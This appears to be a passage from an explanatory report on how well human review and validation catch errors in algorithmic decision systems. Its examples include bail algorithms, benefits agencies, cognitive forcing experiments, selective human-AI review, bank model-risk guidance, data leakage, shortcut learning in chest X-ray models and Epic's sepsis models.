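| Situation | Model's errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, attentive reviewers | 200 | 160 | 40 | 200 | 80 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewers | 1,000 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 900 |
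| Poor model, overrides at random | 1,000 | 20 | 180 | 200 | 1,160 |

A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, judges who improved on the algorithm and judges who did worse overrode it at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election followed more of the recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct by defendants. At Poland's job centres, which used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories until 2019, EDPS reports that some managers discouraged or banned overrides, so a low rate there would reflect the managers' instructions more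 than the algorithm's accuracy.

Agreement with a system doesn't show that the system influenced the reviewer, either. The Wisconsin judge agreed with the algorithm in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation, and in 75% of cases after seeing it. The recommendation therefore changed only about one decision in twenty, though the 75% figure alone could suggest that the judge was deferring to the algorithm most of the time.

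Some official guidance nevertheless treats frequent disagreement as a sign of genuine oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found several documents warning that decisions may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Green objects that people tend to override algorithms in harmful ways, and that if an agency distrusts its algorithm, it should improve it or stop using it. This is a good objection, because such a rule would push people reviewing an accurate model to change correct decisions. But Green may be too pessimistic about overrides in general. He mentions the Allegheny County study only briefly, as an exception, and the Colorado trial came after his paper.

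The time reviewers spend on each decision is useful to know but equally ambiguous. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal, 30 seconds on one without a tag and 99 seconds on one with an alert. Spending less time on the easiest images could be a sensible use of attention or a sign of too much trust in the tag. Very short times can at least rule out a proper review of some tasks, since nobody can read three years of invoices in 16 seconds.

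*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining override rates with the reasons for each override, the time spent and reviews of individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also auditing a sample of the decisions in which the reviewer agreed with the system. This sample matters most because, unlike an override, a missed error leaves no record of disagreement to distinguish it from a correct approval.

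The agency could ask experienced caseworkers to investigate 400 of the 9,800 decisions that its reviewers had accepted. They would find about 2 errors in the first situation in the table, 35 in the second and 40 in the third. Because 35 and 40 are so close, they would also need to check the 200 overrides to tell the second situation from the third. About 150 of the overrides would be right if the reviewers were inattentive, but only 20 if they were overriding at random. This method works for benefits because a caseworker with enough time can usually establish what a claimant was owed. It doesn't work for bail, because a court can't find out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

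## What makes human review more effective?

The most promising way to improve human review is to give people fewer decisions to review. In a large fact-checking experiment, accuracy was highest when an AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Making reviewers think before they accept an output helps them reject wrong outputs, but can also make them reject correct ones. Training reviewers on known failures, adding second reviewers, limiting workloads and planting errors are sensible measures, but there is less evidence for them.

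### Deciding before seeing the output

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's can't anchor on the AI's answer and has their own to compare it with. The radiologists in the PRAIM study worked this way, reading each mammogram before the software showed any alert.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if people answer before or after seeing an AI's prediction, in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a wider range of skin diseases. Some participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and answered again. Others first answered with the prediction visible, then answered again with it hidden.

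The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final answers. Among the public, any difference was probably under 3 percentage points, but the estimate for physicians was too imprecise to rule out a larger one. But seeing the AI first seemed to make people defer to it more. The share of participants who were right only when the AI was right rose by about 8 points among the public, though this could be due to chance. It rose by 19 points among physicians who also got a written explanation from a language model.

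This measure of deference is crude because each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, and the physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. Many of them would therefore have missed those cases even without the AI. Xu nevertheless calls the pattern a form of automation bias in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a suggestion that software should make users give a diagnosis before it shows the AI's. That may be worth trying, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would make the final diagnoses more accurate. The dermatology physicians who used CORA also answered first, and their final diagnosis was right in only about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong.

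A caseworker who decides every claim before seeing the model's answer saves no time, so an agency would probably reserve this method for its most serious decisions.

### Interfaces that force people to think

"Cognitive forcing functions" are features that interrupt people and make them engage with a decision. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals.

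One forcing design made participants choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, a second made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI help. The table shows how often each group removed the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
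|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that participants corrected, though people without AI did much better on the same meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, participants were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so the additional correct suggestions they rejected offset most of the gain. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time. The three forcing designs worked about equally well, so choosing first had no clear advantage over having to wait.

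In a later test with less encouraging results, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, each with a plan and draft produced by an AI. The researchers had planted errors in three of the tasks. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

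Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and those who answered "what if" questions accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than having no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although those who answered them accepted more faulty drafts, so an organisation shouldn't choose a design by asking its reviewers which one they like.

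Both experiments recruited people online who had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. Studies that gave professionals realistic tasks found much weaker automation bias, or none. Forcing may therefore work partly by getting uninterested people to make an effort, which would make it less useful for professionals who already make one.

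### Training, second opinions and workload limits

Training reviewers on a system's known failures should help them tell wrong outputs from right ones, which is more useful than making them generally suspicious. For example, HMRC's staff could have learned to expect false matches among claimants from Northern Ireland. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists potential remedies for automation bias, including helping people form accurate expectations of a system.

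General training and warnings have not reliably stopped people from following flawed AI advice. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training on AI, and planted errors still lowered their scores, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether they would have done worse without it. Despite a warning, the European recruiters and lenders followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Training on specific failures could work better, but an organisation that can describe a failure well enough to teach it may also be able to write software that flags the affected cases.

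The effect of an independent second review depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose each of the benefits agency's reviewers corrects 40% of the 1,000 wrong decisions and wrongly changes 5% of the 9,000 right ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who can override the model | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 400 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Either of two reviewers | 640 | 878 | 1,238 |
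| Two reviewers, if both agree | 160 | 23 | 863 |
| Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements | 352 | 65 | 713 |

Letting either reviewer override the model makes things worse, because two people overturn nearly twice as many correct decisions as one. Having a third reviewer settle disagreements works much better, but there would be about 1,335 of them a month. The real benefits would be smaller, since two caseworkers who read the same incomplete file will often make the same mistake. A second reviewer who can see the first one's decision may also anchor on it.

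The case for workload limits is mostly common sense, and it's less clear whether more time reduces automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes the research on time pressure and multitasking as inconclusive. People also show automation bias when they have only one task, perhaps because some outputs are hard to verify. A caseload limit therefore gives reviewers time to check outputs properly, but doesn't make it likely that they will.

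*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes how people reacted to an unrealistic workload. Computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and to concentrate on borderline cases. The study collected ideas for better interfaces and didn't test whether these approaches caught more errors.

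### Planting errors to measure attention

An organisation can add cases with known errors to its reviewers' ordinary work. Telling reviewers that some cases are tests is meant to keep them alert, and the organisation can measure how many of the known errors they catch. The evidence on alertness comes from visual search, where bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both detection and false alarms.

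Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. If the agency planted 50 wrong decisions and its reviewers caught 20, its best estimate of their correction rate would be 40%, with a plausible range of about 28% to 54%. To measure false overrides, it would need to mix in decisions known to be correct. It would also have to remove the planted cases before any letters went out.

The estimate can still be too high. Managers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and these may be easier to spot than the model's real mistakes. Planting many errors also makes errors less rare, which would weaken any low-prevalence effect.

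### Letting the model decide the cases it handles well

Under selective review, the model decides the cases where it is more accurate than a person, and people decide the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) gives a method for choosing which cases to send to people.

They applied it to checking whether statements are true. For each statement, the AI estimates the probability x that it's true. Anyone who simply follows the AI calls the statement true when x is above 50% and false otherwise, and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the probability that a person gets the answer right after seeing the AI's estimate. If each statement goes to whichever does better, the chance of a right answer is:

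W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

To use the method, an organisation would:

1. *Measure V.* Show people the AI's estimates for cases with known answers, and record how often they are right at each level of x.
2. *Compare.* Find the values of x for which V(x) is higher than both x and 1 − x.
3. *Divide the cases.* Send those cases to people and let the AI decide the others.
4. *Predict the result.* Average W(x) over all cases, according to how often the AI gives each estimate.

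V is called a "sufficient statistic" because it's all the designer needs to know about the people. It already includes any effect that tiredness, overconfidence or distrust of the AI has on their accuracy. This lets the designer compare many arrangements without running an experiment on each. These comparisons rely on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer words it or which policy produced it.

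Agarwal and colleagues measured V by having 1,501 American adults each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the internet and earned more for accurate answers. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, without internet access. When it was completely unsure, with x at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. They were more accurate than the AI when x was between 33% and 69%, and less accurate when the AI was more confident.

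A second group of participants then tried several arrangements. The table also shows the AI's accuracy by itself.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimates | 74.9% |

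Selective review was more accurate than both the AI alone and people who decided every case with the AI's help. Compared with those people, it made 260 fewer errors per 10,000 decisions (2.6 percentage points) and took less than half as much human time in total. Showing people the AI's estimates for the remaining cases brought almost no further improvement.

People did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's estimates would have added only 0.1. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, the radiologists' main error was giving the AI too little weight.

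The method predicted accuracy to within about 1.6 points for all five arrangements tested. Its assumption was not exactly true, because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people.

### Why the model's confidence has to be accurate

Selective review works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a probability of 80%, it's right about 80% of the time. GPT-4o's raw scores weren't automatically calibrated, so the researchers sorted them into 200 groups, found the share of true statements in each group, and used that share as the AI's estimate.

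If they had skipped this step and the AI had given a batch of statements an 81% chance of being true when only 57% were, the rule would have let the AI decide them all without human review. The AI would have been right 57% of the time, while people who saw the correct figure of 57% would have been right about 64% of the time.

Calibration can also fail later because of drift. An organisation can recalibrate if it has recent cases with known answers, so it needs to keep checking a random sample of the cases that the model decides alone. A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for one group. If the benefits agency's model is 95% confident about both employed and self-employed claimants but is often wrong about the self-employed, many of the people who most need human review would not get it under selective review.

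Human review improves accuracy less when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with internet access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. They predict that accuracy would rise to 86.7% with selective review, which would send 13.9% of the statements to people, but fall to 83.0% if people decided every statement with the model's help. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as participants did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

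The experiment counted all errors equally, but a benefits agency might want a person to check every refusal, however confident the model is. The law may also require human involvement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on consent. An agency could let a model refuse claims alone only if one of these exceptions applied.

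### Do reviewers lose their skills?

People who rely on AI may get worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. According to Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, they compared examinations at four Polish clinics in the three months before and after the clinics introduced an AI tool that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

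The study compared examinations done without AI before and after the tool arrived. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, which remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex.

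The main objection is that the study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI. Doctors might have used the tool for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for the other examinations. The results with AI are also puzzling. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. Either the doctors' skills fell by more than the tool could make up for, or something else changed, such as the mix of patients.

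Other research suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study's results as a "reassuring signal" about AI-assisted colonoscopy. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon said only that the Polish data might indicate a loss of skill. Her caution seems right, partly because three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill, although the habit of looking carefully might fade faster.

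A loss of skill among reviewers would matter most when the AI fails or goes offline. An organisation can watch for this loss by having reviewers decide some cases without the AI and comparing their results over time.

### The EDPS checklist

In May 2026, the EU's data protection supervisor published the most concrete official list of oversight measures. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is a self-assessment for EU institutions, though other organisations could use it. It includes most of the measures discussed above:

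- *Measurement.* The organisation tracks its error detection rate and how often people override the system, and reports the results to management. It also audits a sample of decisions, for example 10%.
- *Authority to stop.* Staff can halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without fear of reprisal.
- *Second review.* More than one person independently checks decisions with serious effects, and there is a documented way to settle disagreements.
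- *Time.* Each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing.
- *Training and skill.* Staff practise on known failures and sometimes make decisions without the system.
- *Planted errors.* The organisation regularly inserts anomalies and records how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, provided that this harms neither their performance nor the people affected by the decisions.

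The authority to stop is meant for reviewers like the Robodebt staff, who needed protection more than training. The EDPS also recommends reconsidering oversight arrangements after each system update, because it can make reviewers' earlier training obsolete.

The EDPS advises that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the organisation shouldn't put it into use until it has dealt with the risks. This is sound advice for the benefits agency, whose model gets one decision in ten wrong. Repairing the model would probably help claimants more than adding a second reviewer.

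The checklist sets no passing marks, so an institution could tick the box for having an error detection rate even if the rate was 5%. The checklist also has no specific item for the false override rate, although an institution could estimate this from its records of overrides. The EDPS says the checklist isn't a formal test of legal compliance.

### Checklist audits and tests of oversight

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that a stop button exists and that reviewers were trained on automation bias. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but an office could pass every item even if its reviewers miss most errors.

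In an empirical test, reviewers oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether the reviewers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare different interfaces or working conditions. These tests give direct evidence but take money and expertise, and results from a hospital may not apply to a bank. It's also unclear how often to repeat a test after the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running a test when a checklist is inconclusive.

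A test also needs a definition of success. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals, which the benefits agency could test as follows:

- *Handover.* Staff take over when the system fails. The agency switches the model off for a day and sees whether they can process claims correctly.
- *Error detection.* Staff identify wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. The agency measures how many known errors they correct and how many right decisions they spoil.
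- *Synergy.* People and the system together do better than either alone. The agency compares the final error rate with the model's and with that of caseworkers working without it.

A small agency could start by running the error detection test on old claims. This would cost less than a full study and give the agency more information than signed attendance records from a training course.

### Why automation bias is hard to prove in law

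Suppose a woman loses her benefits because a caseworker approved a model's wrong refusal, and she argues that the caseworker relied too much on the model. Laux and Ruschemeier explain why this would be hard to prove. One mistake isn't enough, because the caseworker might have made it without the model. Psychologists usually demonstrate bias through experiments with many decisions, and recreating the caseworker's job for an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive for a court case. There is also no standard test for this kind of over-reliance, known as automation bias, and it is disputed how well even a well-known test for unconscious social bias predicts behaviour.

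To find that a reviewer was biased towards a wrong decision, a court would also need to know the right one. That may be possible for a benefit with clear rules, but it's harder in hiring, where people may not agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. If ten men and ten women apply and the system selects four men and three women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An employer might still consider the result fair, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and discrimination law doesn't have to follow the provider's threshold.

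The AI Act explicitly makes the provider responsible for enabling reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls the reviewers' workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share this duty to the extent that they control the causes of the bias. They also warn that providers worried about liability could encourage reviewers to override the system too often, which would harm people about whom the system had decided correctly.

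For now, they expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and records, including time stamps that might reveal hurried approvals. They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require something so expensive for all high-risk systems.

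## Does validation predict how a model will perform in use?

Validation predicts a model's performance well when the test cases resemble the cases the model will be used on, and it can be badly wrong when they don't. Outside researchers checked six hospital models from one American software company and found that two were about as accurate as the company had reported and four were less accurate. Tests like these regularly find faults, but there is much less evidence that requiring organisations to validate their models reduces harm.

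### The steps of a validation

Suppose the benefits agency is thinking of buying its model from a supplier. A thorough validation would go roughly like this:

1. *State the use and the acceptable error.* The agency writes down that the model will decide ordinary claims, and that it will accept at most 5% wrong decisions overall and 8% in any large group. It does this before it sees any results.
2. *Check the design and the data.* Someone who didn't build the model asks what information it uses, and whether the past decisions it learned from were right.
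3. *Test on held-out data.* The supplier runs the model on claims that it kept out of the training data.
4. *Validate externally.* The agency runs the model on its own claims, which the supplier has never seen.
5. *Test groups and calibration.* The agency works out the error rate for self-employed claimants separately. It also checks whether the model's confidence is accurate.
6. *Stress the model.* The agency tries claims with missing payslips or four employers, and makes small changes that shouldn't affect the decision.
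7. *Set limits of use.* If the model does badly on claims with foreign income, caseworkers decide those.
8. *Monitor for drift.* The agency keeps checking the model's decisions after release.

Stress tests can reveal differences between models that tests on held-out data miss. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, a paper on exporting AI models to poorer countries, cites research in which models that did equally well on held-out data behaved differently under stress or in new settings. Two models with the same 5% error rate could therefore get quite different claimants' cases wrong.

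### Validation at US banks

American bank regulators have published guidance on validating models since at least 2000. From 2011 the main text was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which divides validation into three components. A bank with a model that predicts which borrowers will default might apply them as follows:

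- *Conceptual soundness.* Validators examine the design, assumptions and choice of data. They might ask whether a model built on salaried borrowers makes sense for people who run their own businesses.
- *Outcomes analysis.* They compare predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of a group would default and 6% did, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.
- *Ongoing monitoring.* They check whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

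The 2011 guidance describes back-testing, a form of outcomes analysis in which the bank compares forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers didn't use to build the model. Testing on held-out cases from the original data is useful but can't replace back-testing, because those cases come from the same economic conditions as the training data.

In lending, as in bail, outcomes analysis can't cover the people who were refused, because a bank never learns whether they would have repaid. The 2026 guidance also defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, so a bank could follow it carefully and still pay little attention to creditworthy people it refuses because of its model.

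Both versions rely on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. Under SR 26-2, these people need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. The 2011 version was more specific about independence, saying that validators should generally not be responsible for developing or using the model, and should have no stake in whether it passes. It also suggested judging validators' influence by the record of cases where their findings led the bank to change a model or how it used one. The benefits agency could apply the same test by counting how many models its own validators have stopped or altered.

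The new guidance is looser in several ways. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model. It says validation generally comes before first use, but allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, if the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. It also says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. This is reasonable, since a separate department can still approve every model it reviews, but it makes independence harder for an outsider to check.

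SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it leaves out generative AI. Regulators won't criticise a bank simply for not following it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

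Banks that buy models face the same difficulty as the benefits agency, because a supplier may refuse to reveal its code, data or methods. Under SR 26-2, they should still understand how a purchased model works and check its results. A bank can check the results even if the supplier withholds this information, because it has its own customers' records.

SR 11-7 also treated overrides as evidence about the model. If staff often override the model, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, it probably needs work. Better results are a much more reliable sign of this than frequent overrides, since bail judges often overrode a risk score and mostly made the results worse.

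### How much a test can prove

Suppose the agency tries the supplier's model on 300 claims and the model gets every one right. It could still make mistakes on other claims. If its true error rate were 1%, it would get 300 claims in a row right about 5% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. A perfect score would be even less likely at higher error rates, so statisticians say that the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%.

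For n cases without an error, the bound is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n for all but very small tests, which makes it easy to work out in one's head.

| Test cases, all decided correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is a problem for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 claims came from people with disabilities, the model could get all 30 right and the true error rate for them could still be nearly 10%. The agency had decided to accept no more than 8% in any large group, so this result couldn't show that the model met its standard. The agency would need at least 36 of these claims if the model made no errors, and more if it made any.

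Errors raise the bound quickly. Three errors in 300 claims is a measured error rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%.

These figures hold only if the test claims are a random sample of the claims the model will decide. Suppose the agency takes its 300 claims from an archive of closed cases, and self-employed people's claims are missing because they take longer to close. The model might be wrong on 1% of the claims in the archive and on 30% of self-employed people's claims. If a fifth of the claims it decides in use come from self-employed people, its error rate will be 6.8%. Testing 30,000 claims from the same archive would only measure the 1% more precisely.

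The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. If the 300 claims came from 60 families with five claims each, the model might get all of a family's claims right for the same reason, and the test would provide less evidence than 300 independent claims would.

A test result is also weaker evidence if the supplier has made repeated attempts. A model with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 300 claims. If the supplier tried 20 such models on the same claims, and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got a perfect score. The agency should therefore keep its test claims secret and ask how many versions the supplier has tried on them.

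### Leakage between training and testing

Data leakage happens when a flaw in how developers collect, divide or prepare data makes the answer easier to predict in the test than in real use. For example, if the same claim appears in both the training data and the test data, the model can answer correctly by remembering it.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews that had found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They sort it into eight types, which fall into three groups:

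- *The training and test data aren't properly separate.* Researchers may have no test set at all, prepare both sets together, choose the model's inputs by looking at both, or leave duplicates in.
- *The model uses information it shouldn't have.* One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
- *The test data differs from the cases of interest.* It may include events from before the training period, patients who also appear in the training data, or an unrepresentative selection of people or places.

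Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan also found leakage in every paper making this claim that they reviewed. Once they corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 294 affected papers shows that leakage is widespread, but it can't show what share of all studies have it, because they started from reviews that had already found errors. The count is probably too low for the fields they covered, since most of the reviewers read only the papers and didn't check the code.

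Leakage is especially troublesome for a buyer because a supplier can make these mistakes in good faith and report an excellent score. The agency can protect itself by testing the model on claims it received after training ended. This rules out duplicates and events from the wrong period, but not the second kind of leakage. For example, the model might use a field that caseworkers fill in only after deciding a claim.

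### Models that recognise the hospital

A model can also do well on a properly separated test by using a shortcut, a signal that goes with the right answer in the available data but has no real connection to it. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on software for finding shortcuts in medical imaging, mentions models that detected collapsed lungs from the presence of a chest drain. Chest drains are a treatment for collapsed lungs, so these models were good at finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

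The clearest demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. It reports accuracy as AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients with pneumonia above those without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data from the two. Another model identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came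 from more than 99.9% of the time, so the pneumonia model could have used the same information.

The score of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals it came from. When the researchers tested the model on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Recognising the hospital helps a model only when the test mixes patients from both, and a doctor at one hospital uses it only on that hospital's patients. Anyone with the original data could have found the lower scores by splitting the results by hospital.

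To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built new training sets with controlled pneumonia rates at each hospital. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model scored better on new X-rays from those two hospitals than when the rates were equal, but it did no better on X-rays from Indiana.

Performance doesn't always fall at a new hospital. The models trained at only one hospital did about as well on Indiana's X-rays as on X-rays from their own hospital. But only 39 of Indiana's 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia, so these comparisons could easily have missed a moderate fall.

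Training a model on similar data from nearby hospitals doesn't reliably prevent it from doing worse elsewhere. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays lost half of their predictive performance on data from other hospitals. A model trained on X-rays from a single region also did much worse on outside data, although the researchers had expected it to learn fewer shortcuts.

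### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to many American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis but raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert would be most useful.

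Epic objected to the choice of threshold. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. That's true, but the model would also miss more cases, and its AUC wouldn't change, because AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold.

The definition of sepsis better explains part of the gap. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little use to patients. A model can be good at predicting which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis and much worse at predicting who is about to fall ill. Stating the intended use, the first step of a validation, is meant to prevent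 this confusion.

The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually prescribe them because they already suspect an infection, so this resembles the leakage in the blood pressure study. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

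Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined the outside studies of Epic's models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The table compares Epic's AUC with the review's for the six models that have both.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | AUC in outside studies | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient getting worse | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
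| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | One study |
| Return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Death in the longer term | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The developer's own tests therefore predicted average performance well for two or three of the models and poorly for the rest. Even when the prediction was accurate, an individual hospital couldn't rely on getting average performance. The model that predicts whether patients will get worse did well in most places, but much less well in one group of patients with COVID-19.

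Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it performed better than the first version at all four.

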